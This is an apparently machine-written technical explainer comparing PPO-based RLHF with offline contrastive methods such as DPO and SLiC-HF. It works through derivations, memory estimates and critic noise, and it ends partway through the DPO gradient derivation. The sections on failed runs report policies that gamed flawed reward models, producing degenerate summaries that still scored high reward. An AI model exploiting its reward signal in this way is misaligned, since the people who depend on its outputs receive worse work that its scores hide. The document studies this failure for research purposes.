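# Offline contrastive preference optimisation as an alternative to actor-critic RLHF, and why it can overfit to deterministic preferences

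## How is a language model trained on human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. A pretrained language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Further training on well-written examples teaches it to imitate them, but imitation is only a rough stand-in for quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that an imitation loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking one synonym over another. Their team at OpenAI asked people to compare summaries and trained models on the comparisons. Readers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained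 by imitation alone.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already contained the main parts of RLHF, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made the method famous. In 2023 several groups proposed skipping the reinforcement learning and training the language model directly on the stored comparisons. The best-known version is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived from the same mathematics as RLHF. Both the appeal of skipping reinforcement learning and the main theoretical objection to it follow from that mathematics.

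### A preference pair

A Reddit user wrote that she was anxious about shopping for wedding dresses. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she feared she would burst into tears and offend her future mother-in-law, who was coming to help. She was also struggling to get her bridal party together. One machine-written summary described her doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party could get things done. Another mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law.

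Seven workers judged these two summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, and four chose the first while three chose the second. The researchers had picked the example because it was difficult. The first summary is inaccurate, since the woman never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, while the second is accurate but misses most of the post.

Each worker's judgment is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x (here the post), a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The released dataset has other columns too, such as which model wrote each summary and sometimes how confident the rater was. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces the work, lists these columns. The standard training loss uses only the prompt, the two responses and the label marking which response was preferred.

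Each label records only which response one person preferred. If the dataset holds the judgment of just one of those four workers, it doesn't record the three people who disagreed. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. By that definition, the best estimate for the wedding summaries is 4/7, or 57%, and a single label is like one toss of a slightly biased coin. People also disagree outside hand-picked cases. On a subset of the summary comparisons, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

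### The four models

The *policy*, written π, is the language model being trained. The probability it assigns to a response is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. These products shrink quickly (twenty tokens with a probability of one half each give about one in a million), so the formulas use logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

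The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The *reward model* is a separate network that outputs a single score for a prompt and a complete response. The *critic*, or value network, predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for the policy, the reward model and the critic. "Actor-critic" RLHF is named for the joint training of the policy (the actor) and the critic.

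### Fitting a reward model to labels

Labels record choices, and a reward model outputs numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a positive strength and sets the chance that a response wins a comparison at its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the reward, the rule becomes

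P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives an even chance. A gap of 1.39 gives odds of about four to one, or an 80% preference, because e^1.39 is about 4. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. This let Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

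Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

which is the ordinary logistic loss of a two-way classifier. Suppose that the model puts one response 1.39 ahead of the other. A label that agrees costs 0.22, and a label that disagrees costs 1.61. If eight labels in ten agree, the average cost is 0.50, and no other gap gives a lower average. The fitted gap therefore reproduces the split among the raters. A split of four to three, as with the wedding summaries, corresponds to a gap of only 0.29.

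The rule is a fairly strong assumption about people. It requires a single score per response to account for every comparison, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the rule a useful approximation that often works well.

In practice, the reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Engineers replace the last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs one number. They read that number at the final token of the response, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. Huang and colleagues trained the model for one pass over about 93,000 comparisons, and Lambert reports that a single pass is the common practice because more passes lead to overfitting.

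### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to look for the policy with the highest expected score. That tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen a limited range of responses, and its scores outside that range are unreliable, so a policy with no other constraint can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

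where the expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and over responses from the policy itself. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, with the penalty's strength, β, set to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The final divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. The penalty a policy needs also seems to depend on how reliable the reward model is. The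 experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 with smaller reward models, but runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model benefited from a lower value, 0.0325.

### The policy that maximises the objective

For a given reward function, this objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

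Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution; it only fails to sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. So the policy that maximises the objective is π*, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

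An example with two responses, A and B, is enough to show how this behaves. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7, and the reward is 1.39 for A and zero for B.

| β | Factor exp(r/β) on A | Probability of A under π* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000,000 | 0.999998 |

At β = 10 the policy hardly differs from the reference model. At β = 1 the optimal policy π* favours A but still sometimes answers B. It scores 0.64 on the objective, compared with 0.42 for the reference model and 0.18 for a policy that always answers A. Always answering A earns the most reward, but the penalty for diverging from the reference model outweighs the extra reward.

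A rearrangement of the formula matters a great deal for what came later. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from the other removes Z:

log[π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π*(B)/π_ref(B)] = (r(A) − r(B))/β.

When A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the left side is called the *margin*, m. It measures how far the policy has shifted towards A relative to the reference model. At the optimum, the margin equals the reward gap divided by β, so the reward gap can be computed from the policy and the reference model alone.

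Nobody can compute π* directly for real responses, because Z is a sum over every text the model could produce. The objective also can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, because a response is a sequence of discrete choices. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning.

### Three stages, and one step of PPO

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. First, supervised fine-tuning teaches a pretrained model to answer prompts by imitating examples, roughly 10,000 of them according to Lambert. The resulting model serves as both the reference model and the starting point of the policy. Second, people compare responses, and engineers fit a reward model to these comparisons. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this stage. Third, an algorithm improves the policy against the reward model, for which InstructGPT used another 31,000 prompts. That algorithm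 was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following step many times.

*Sample.* The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.

The reward model scores each finished response. The reference model computes the probabilities of the same tokens, which the algorithm uses to calculate the KL penalty it subtracts from the reward. The usual implementation applies the penalty at each token but adds the score only at the last one.

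At each token, the critic predicts the final reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction, so it measures how much better or worse the response did than expected. In an example of Lambert's, the final reward is 0.73 and the critic predicts 0.45 early in the response, so the advantage there is 0.28. By the last token the prediction has risen to 0.73 and the advantage is zero. Subtracting the prediction makes the updates less noisy. Most implementations use a more elaborate version that combines prediction errors over several tokens.

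The algorithm then updates the policy by raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. To limit the change, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response. If the limit is 20%, the algorithm stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is more than 20% above that earlier value. This clipping restricts how far the policy moves on one batch, and its comparison point moves along with training. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with π_ref, which stays fixed throughout.

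A squared-error loss updates the critic, moving its predictions towards the rewards that followed. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own parameters because updating parameters shared with the policy could damage the policy early in training. They initialised the critic as a copy of the reward model.

Then the policy generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. According to Huang and colleagues, the program typically has to hold three or four models in memory.

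### Offline, contrastive and "unregularised"

PPO is an *online* method because it learns from responses that the policy generates during training. An *offline* method learns from a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy during training. In this report, "offline" always refers to how the policy is trained. Stiennon and colleagues call their own work offline because they collected human labels in large batches, but their policy still learned from its own samples through PPO.

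In online training, the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, and its errors on them directly affect the policy. An offline method that trains on stored pairs doesn't depend on these scores, but it gets no feedback on new responses the policy comes to favour during training.

A loss is *contrastive* if it depends on a comparison between two or more examples, rather than on each example separately. The reward-model loss is contrastive because it depends only on the gap between two scores. The supervised fine-tuning loss is not contrastive, because it raises the probability of one response without comparing it to any other.

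DPO is both offline and contrastive. Its loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's, with β times the margin in place of the reward gap. The margin contains the reference model, π_ref, so calling DPO "unregularised" cannot mean that its formula lacks a reference model or β.

According to the analysis by Azar and colleagues, the penalty restrains the policy only while the reward gap is finite. If one response in a pair wins every time, the gap is infinite under the Bradley-Terry model, and π* gives the losing response a probability of zero for any value of β. In theory, training on such a pair therefore leads to the same result whether or not the loss includes a reference model.

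## Why was actor-critic RLHF considered unstable and expensive?

By 2023, people who had run PPO on language models were calling it unstable and expensive. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, from Fudan University and ByteDance, said that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting RLHF at all. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023), from Google, proposed an offline method and remarked that coordinating PPO takes niche expertise. Yet PPO owes its place in RLHF partly to a reputation for stability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes its dominance to the limits it puts on each update, which stop a policy from moving destructively far from what it learned in pretraining.

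Some of the instability and expense of actor-critic RLHF comes from the critic and from generating text during training. But much of the apparent instability seems to have come from the reward model.

### Memory

Zhao and colleagues compared the PPO set-up of Stiennon and colleagues with two variants of SLiC-HF, which trains on pairs of responses as DPO does. In the sampled variant, a frozen supervised model generates eight responses to each prompt before training begins, and a ranking model sorts them into better and worse. The direct variant uses the human-labelled pairs as they are. Their count follows, where p is the number of parameters in the policy.

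| | PPO | SLiC-HF, sampled | SLiC-HF, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | reward, critic, reference | ranking | none |
| Weights in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Parameters updated per step | 2p | p | p |
| Responses sampled | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | none |
| When sampling happens | during training, batch by batch | before training, all at once | never |

The 4p covers the policy, critic, reward model and reference model, which are all the same size here, and the 2p covers the policy and critic.

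The critic can share a network with the policy, as it did in the 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues tried both shared and separate networks. Separate networks reached clearly higher reward, which fits their concern about sharing parameters, but they acknowledged that this used more memory.

Counting each model's weights once understates how much the critic costs. A frozen model needs only 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision, but a model in training needs far more. The usual arrangement, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, stores a 16-bit weight (2 bytes), a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit master copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two 32-bit running averages that Adam uses to scale its steps (8 bytes). That makes 16 bytes per parameter. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),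 describes this combination of 16-bit weights, 32-bit master copies and Adam. For a policy with 7 billion parameters and other models of the same size, the memory in gigabytes comes to:

| | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| DPO | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |
| DPO, reference log-probabilities stored | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |
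| SLiC-HF | 112 | – | – | – | 112 |

By this count, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO and 2.25 times as much as SLiC-HF, well below the factor of four found by counting weights. The critic accounts for 112 of the 126 extra gigabytes that PPO needs compared with DPO.

SLiC-HF needs no reference model in memory because it keeps the policy near its starting point with an ordinary imitation loss on target texts. DPO can also train without one in memory, because the responses in its dataset never change. An engineer can run the reference model over them once and store one log-probability for each, which takes less than a megabyte for the roughly 93,000 summary comparisons. PPO can't precompute these values because the policy generates new responses during training.

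The table assumes that every parameter of the policy and critic is trainable and that all the models are held in GPU memory. It leaves out activations, which are the intermediate results a network keeps for computing gradients, and the cache a model builds up while generating text. Activations count somewhat against DPO, which processes two responses per prompt. The cache can also be large. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, had 32 layers of width 4,096, so its cache would take about half a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision. Each batch for this model held 256 posts of up to 512 tokens, each with a summary of up to 48 tokens. Sampling a whole batch at once could take another 75 gigabytes across the machines.

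Engineers can reduce the memory each GPU needs. Huang and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy with PPO on machines with eight H100 GPUs. Their software divided the gradients and optimiser data among the GPUs but kept a full copy of the 16-bit weights on each one. By the byte count above, the four models would then fill about 79 of the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. That leaves almost no room for activations, which is presumably why they moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory. This reduces the total to about 52 gigabytes per GPU. DPO with the same software would need about 40, with its reference model still on the GPU.

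The size of the critic and the reward model matters more than any of this. InstructGPT's developers used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, and started the critic from it. With the largest policy, the policy and reference model take 3,150 gigabytes by the same count, and the critic and reward model add only 108, about 3%. They would have added another 3,150 if both had been as large as the policy. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. With the smallest policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the same 108 gigabytes come on top of just 23. PPO therefore doubles the memory when the critic and reward model are as large as the policy, but it can add far less or far more when they are not.

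SLiC-HF's saving is also limited because its sampled variant requires a trained ranking model. Zhao and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters, while the policy in most of their experiments had 770 million. Smaller ranking models did not converge reliably. The ranking model isn't needed while the policy trains, so the p in their table is correct, but a laboratory without the hardware to train an 11-billion-parameter model could not have used the same setup.

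### Sampling during training

The PPO runs of Stiennon and colleagues went through a million responses, in batches of 512 for the smaller policy. The policy changes after each batch, so the next batch can't start until the update finishes. This requires about 1,950 consecutive rounds of generation, and within each round the model writes its summaries one token at a time. SLiC-HF's sampled variant generates nearly as many responses, but they all come from one frozen model, so any number of machines can produce them at once. Eight responses share each prompt, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result.

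PPO reuses its samples to some extent. Both OpenAI's runs and the reproduction by Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch before discarding it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that PPO is inherently sample-inefficient because every update step needs new responses.

In the reproduction, PPO trained on a million responses, with four passes each for the policy and the critic, which comes to about eight million updates on single responses. The DPO runs in the same paper made one pass over the 93,000 comparisons, or about 186,000 responses. By this rough count, PPO made more than forty times as many updates, not including the work of generating and scoring responses. That ratio applies only to this recipe, however. The researchers took the figure of a million from the original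 work, and a shorter run might have done nearly as well.

### Noise in the policy gradient

Rafailov and colleagues offered a theoretical diagnosis of the instability. It starts from the result that maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the divergence of the policy from the optimal policy. Writing out that divergence and multiplying by −β gives the quantity to maximise:

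E[ r(y) − β log Z − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ],

where the average runs over the policy's own responses. This is the RLHF objective with one extra term, β log Z, where Z is the normaliser of π*. For a given prompt it is the same number for every response, so leaving it out does not change which policy is best. It does affect how noisy training is.

A policy-gradient algorithm uses sampled responses to estimate how to change the policy's parameters to increase the average reward. For each response y, it multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(y), the direction of parameter change that makes y more likely. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward can make these estimates vary much less. It doesn't change their average, because probabilities sum to one and so ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

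In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7, their rewards are 1.39 and zero, and β = 1. We can add 10 to both rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero. If we describe the policy by a single number, the log-odds of A, the derivative of log π with respect to that number is 0.7 for A and −0.3 for B.

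| Baseline | Estimate from a sample of A | Estimate from a sample of B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.97 | −3.00 | 0.29 | 5.03 |
| β log Z = 10.64 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| An inaccurate guess, 9.00 | 1.67 | −0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

All three average to the same small, correct push towards A. But without a baseline, each sample of B pushes the policy hard away from A, and B is sampled 70% of the time. Matching the second row's precision without a baseline would take about 1,100 times as many samples. An offset of 10 is fairly large, but real reward models have arbitrary offsets. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes with average scores of 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8, and the standard deviation within each model was only 1.4 to 1.9.

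Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z as the soft value function of the reference model, a kind of average of the rewards for that model's responses that gives more weight to higher rewards. In the example without the added 10, it equals 0.64, between the plain average of 0.42 and the maximum of 1.39. It approaches the maximum as β shrinks.

Z cannot feasibly be computed for real responses, so RLHF has to use a substitute. One option is a learned value function, or critic, which according to the DPO paper "can also be difficult to optimize". Another is to normalise rewards by the score of a human-written response, which the paper describes as a single-sample estimate of the normaliser. DPO needs neither, because Z cancels when its loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

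This argument explains very well why policy gradients need a baseline. It is a weaker case against actor-critic RLHF, which already has one. Everything said about the critic itself rests on that short remark about optimisation, and the discussion includes no experiment that measures the noise. Even a mediocre baseline helps a lot. The guess in the last row of the table is off by 1.64, more than the gap between the two rewards, but still removes over 80% of the standard deviation.

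### Fitting the critic

An inaccurate critic does more harm in PPO than the table suggests, because PPO uses the critic's predictions in place of part of the reward as well as subtracting them. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, compares the prediction at each token with a weighted mixture of the critic's later predictions and the final score. A parameter λ sets the weights. Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both set it to 0.95. For the first token of a 48-token summary, the final score then has a weight of 0.95^47, or about 9%, and the critic's predictions at later tokens supply the other 91% (leaving aside the KL penalty). If these predictions are wrong, the update to the early tokens can point in the wrong direction, and averaging over more samples will not correct it. Setting λ to 1 would remove this dependence but add noise.

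Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may suffer from noisy estimates for the same reason that people would find it very difficult to judge a response from its opening words. They conjecture that SLiC-HF trains more stably because it has no critic. The comparison with people is inexact, since the critic has the more definite task of predicting the average score over the ways the current policy might finish the text. But this average shifts whenever the policy changes, so the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions.

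There is some direct evidence that the critic starts out making poor predictions. It begins as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score only finished text. Huang and colleagues printed the scores that one of their reward models gave at each token of a summary. The finished summary scored 0.65, but the scores over the first six tokens lay between −4.5 and −7.0. In every response they inspected, the scores before the end were almost always negative. A new critic therefore predicts a very low score for nearly any unfinished summary, even one that turns out well. Huang and colleagues still favour this starting point because earlier work found that it improves the first updates to the policy.

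Some standard remedies address this weakness. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents an open-source training library, lists eleven tricks for stabilising PPO. One freezes the policy at the start of training to give the critic time to improve, and another gives the critic a higher learning rate than the policy. In the experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the critic's learning rate was 3.3 times the policy's. InstructGPT's developers kept the critic small partly because they found that training reward models with 175 billion parameters was less stable, which made these models worse starting points for a critic.

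### Failed runs

The clearest numbers on instability come from repeating the same run with different random seeds. Huang and colleagues trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the reference model. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Some of the bad summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

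The two policies wrote bad summaries but scored higher than the others on the quantity PPO maximises, the reward minus the penalty. The reward models seem to be at fault. The smallest ones agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. With a more accurate critic, the policies would probably have learned to write the same bad summaries sooner.

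*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* describes similar failures with a 7-billion-parameter policy. In a plain version of PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses any better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which the researchers call pattern collapse. Its responses also grew longer and more predictable. Because neither the reward nor the loss revealed the problem, the researchers recommend tracking response length, the KL divergence and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own text.

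They then tested several fixes. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference, although earlier research outside language modelling had found it useful. When they standardised the rewards and capped them at ±0.3, training looked stable for a time, but the warning measures kept rising slowly, which suggests that a longer run would also have collapsed. Only a penalty based on KL divergence or entropy (how widely the policy spreads its probability) kept training stable for long. Both penalties restrain the policy and leave the critic in place.

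Coding decisions also matter. Dropout, a common technique, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes a token's probability change from one calculation to the next even if the policy has learned nothing. This noise affects PPO's clipping and makes the KL penalty unreliable, so Huang and colleagues disabled dropout. They also assigned a fixed score of −1 to summaries that never reach an end-of-text marker, because the reward model's output for such texts is meaningless.

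Of the 25 such details they list, only six concern PPO training. Ten concern the reward model, and most of the rest concern the data. Some of the data details apply to any method. For example, a common shortcut reuses the end-of-text marker as padding, and a model fine-tuned this way may never learn to stop generating text. The researchers also used one learning rate for every stage and model size, without searching for a better one, and their larger policies trained well. This is evidence against the view that PPO needs endless tuning, although they took most of their other settings from OpenAI's earlier work.

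Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO because they considered it too difficult to reimplement properly. Instead, they used the summaries that OpenAI had released. Their first-hand evidence on stability therefore concerns SLiC-HF, and it is mixed. The sampled variant converged reliably. The direct variant was unstable even though it had no critic, no reward model in its loss and no sampling. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer, so the researchers used their ranking model to choose a good checkpoint. They suspect that the stored responses, which came from other models, differed too much from what their own model would write.

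### Dropping only the critic

A baseline does not have to come from a network. The policy can write several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm can judge each by comparison with the rest. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), named after a classic policy-gradient algorithm, subtracts the average score of the other responses. For k responses with rewards r_1 to r_k,

advantage of response i = r_i − (1/(k−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

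Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. RLOO gives them advantages of 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, and GRPO gives 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these advantages, so the arbitrary offset no longer adds noise as it did in the earlier example. RLOO leaves each response's own score out of its baseline to keep the baseline independent of the response. Including it would shrink the average update by a factor of (k−1)/k, where k is the number of responses. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives a prompt whose responses score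 almost the same as much influence as one whose responses differ widely.

Both methods address most of the objections to the critic. The score of one human-written response can be treated as a single-sample estimate of the baseline, but in a group of eight responses, each has the other seven as samples, all from the current policy. These methods also don't need a network to estimate the value of a partial response, because they usually give every token in a response the same advantage. The drawback is that a good opening gets the same signal as a bad ending.

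Removing the critic also weakens the memory argument for DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter example, it cuts PPO's memory use from 252 gigabytes to 140, compared with 126 for DPO. The 14-gigabyte difference is the reward model. On tasks where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, the reward model can be removed too, and the online method then holds the same two models in memory as DPO.

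RLOO and GRPO still sample during training, and they need several responses to every prompt. Where they use a learned reward model, the policy can still drift into text that the reward model scores too highly, as it did in the failed runs above. Because these online methods also remove the critic, an argument for offline training has to rest on the compute needed for sampling or on distrust of the reward model's scores for new text.

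## How do DPO and SLiC-HF learn from pairs without a critic?

DPO and SLiC-HF need neither a critic nor any other baseline, because they draw no samples from the policy during training. Their losses depend only on the probabilities that the policy assigns to texts already in the dataset, so ordinary backpropagation computes the exact gradient for each pair. The only noise in the gradient comes from the choice of batch, as in supervised training.

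DPO derives its loss by rearranging the solution of the RLHF objective. SLiC-HF, which grew out of earlier work on summarisation, forms its loss by adding an imitation term to a simple ranking rule.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The optimal policy for a reward r, derived earlier, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues went the other way and solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

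r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), but it is the same for both responses in a pair, since they answer the same prompt. It therefore cancels in the reward gap, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] = βm.

The probability that a rater prefers y_w is therefore σ(βm). The Z terms cancel only because both answers share a prompt. If the answers were to different prompts, β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain in the gap, and the loss would again contain sums that nobody can evaluate.

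So far m has described the optimal policy. The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(βm).

This logistic regression replaces both the reward-modelling and reinforcement-learning stages of RLHF, because a policy that fits the labels is already optimal for the rewards it implies.

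Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, which makes the rejected response about 7.4 times as likely. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, as for every pair at the start. After some training the policy gives −39 and −41. Then

m = (−39 + 40) − (−41 + 38) = 1 + 3 = 4.

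With β at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, βm is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% preference and a loss of 0.513. By this measure the preference is still mild, even though the preferred response has gone from 7.4 times less likely than the rejected one to 7.4 times more likely. An 80% preference needs a margin of 13.9, which multiplies the original odds by about a million. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for summarisation, where a margin of 2.8 is enough for an 80% preference.

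Each DPO training step processes a batch of pairs, 64 by default. Because the responses already exist, the policy can compute the probabilities of all their tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. The program sums the token log-probabilities for each response, subtracts the reference model's sum for the same response, and updates only the policy. The loss function in the DPO paper's appendix is seven lines of code.

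Ideally, the reference model writes both responses and people then label them, but public datasets often contain text from another model. For Anthropic's dialogue data, whose source model was unknown, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as π_ref. This brings the reference model closer only to the preferred responses in the dataset.

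The derivation also extends to rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining responses. Every choice is among responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels again.

### The implicit reward

The quantity

r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

is the policy's *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model. After training, an engineer can use it to rank responses to a prompt without a separate reward network, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

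Rafailov and colleagues proved that leaving β log Z(x) out of the implicit reward doesn't limit the preferences or optimal policies it can represent, compared with a separate reward model. They call two rewards equivalent if their difference, like β log Z(x), depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because preferences depend only on the gap between the two responses' rewards. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because the shift multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

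The theorem assumes that β is positive and that π_ref gives every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Under these assumptions, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is a probability distribution.

The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward r. The result is equivalent to r because Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and it equals β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] by the formula for r above. To show uniqueness, suppose two equivalent rewards have this form, with policies π and π′, and differ by f(x). Then π′ = π · exp(f(x)/β). Since π and π′ each sum to one over all responses, f(x) must be zero.

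The two-response example from earlier has reference probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and β = 1. These three rewards all belong to one class:

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap | Sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.39 | 10 | 1.39 | about 42,000 |
| 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 0.744 | −0.642 | 1.39 | 1 |

The last row is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, which gives A a probability of 0.63. It is the only row that has a sum of one in the final column. The same condition fixes the offset for every prompt, so if a response to one prompt has a higher implicit reward than a response to another, that doesn't mean people would like it better.

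Language models formally meet the condition on π_ref because they give every token some probability. In the deep-learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) points out that the probabilities of whole sequences can still be extremely small, and treats the underlying formula as an idealised calculation over a finite set of responses. The theorem also allows π to be any distribution, but a real network of a given size can represent only some distributions.

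A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns which rewards a policy can represent, and training has to find one from a finite set of pairs. Suppose there are three possible responses and raters have compared only A with B. Take β = 1 again:

| | A | B | C | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.39 |
| Policy 2 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.945 | 1.39 |

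Both policies have the same DPO loss, but the second has cut the preferred response's probability to a fifth of what it was and moved almost all the probability to C, which nobody has judged. How the network generalises from the labelled pairs determines which policy training approaches. RLHF has a similar problem because its reward model must also score C without a label, but its policy generates C during training, and the KL penalty discourages it from doing so too often. DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the rewards and policies are unrestricted and the data determine the preference between every pair of responses. With real networks and datasets, they can produce different policies.

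### The gradient and its weight

The slope of −log σ(βm) with respect to m is −β σ(−βm). The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out when we differentiate m itself. The gradient for one pair is

−β σ(−βm) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

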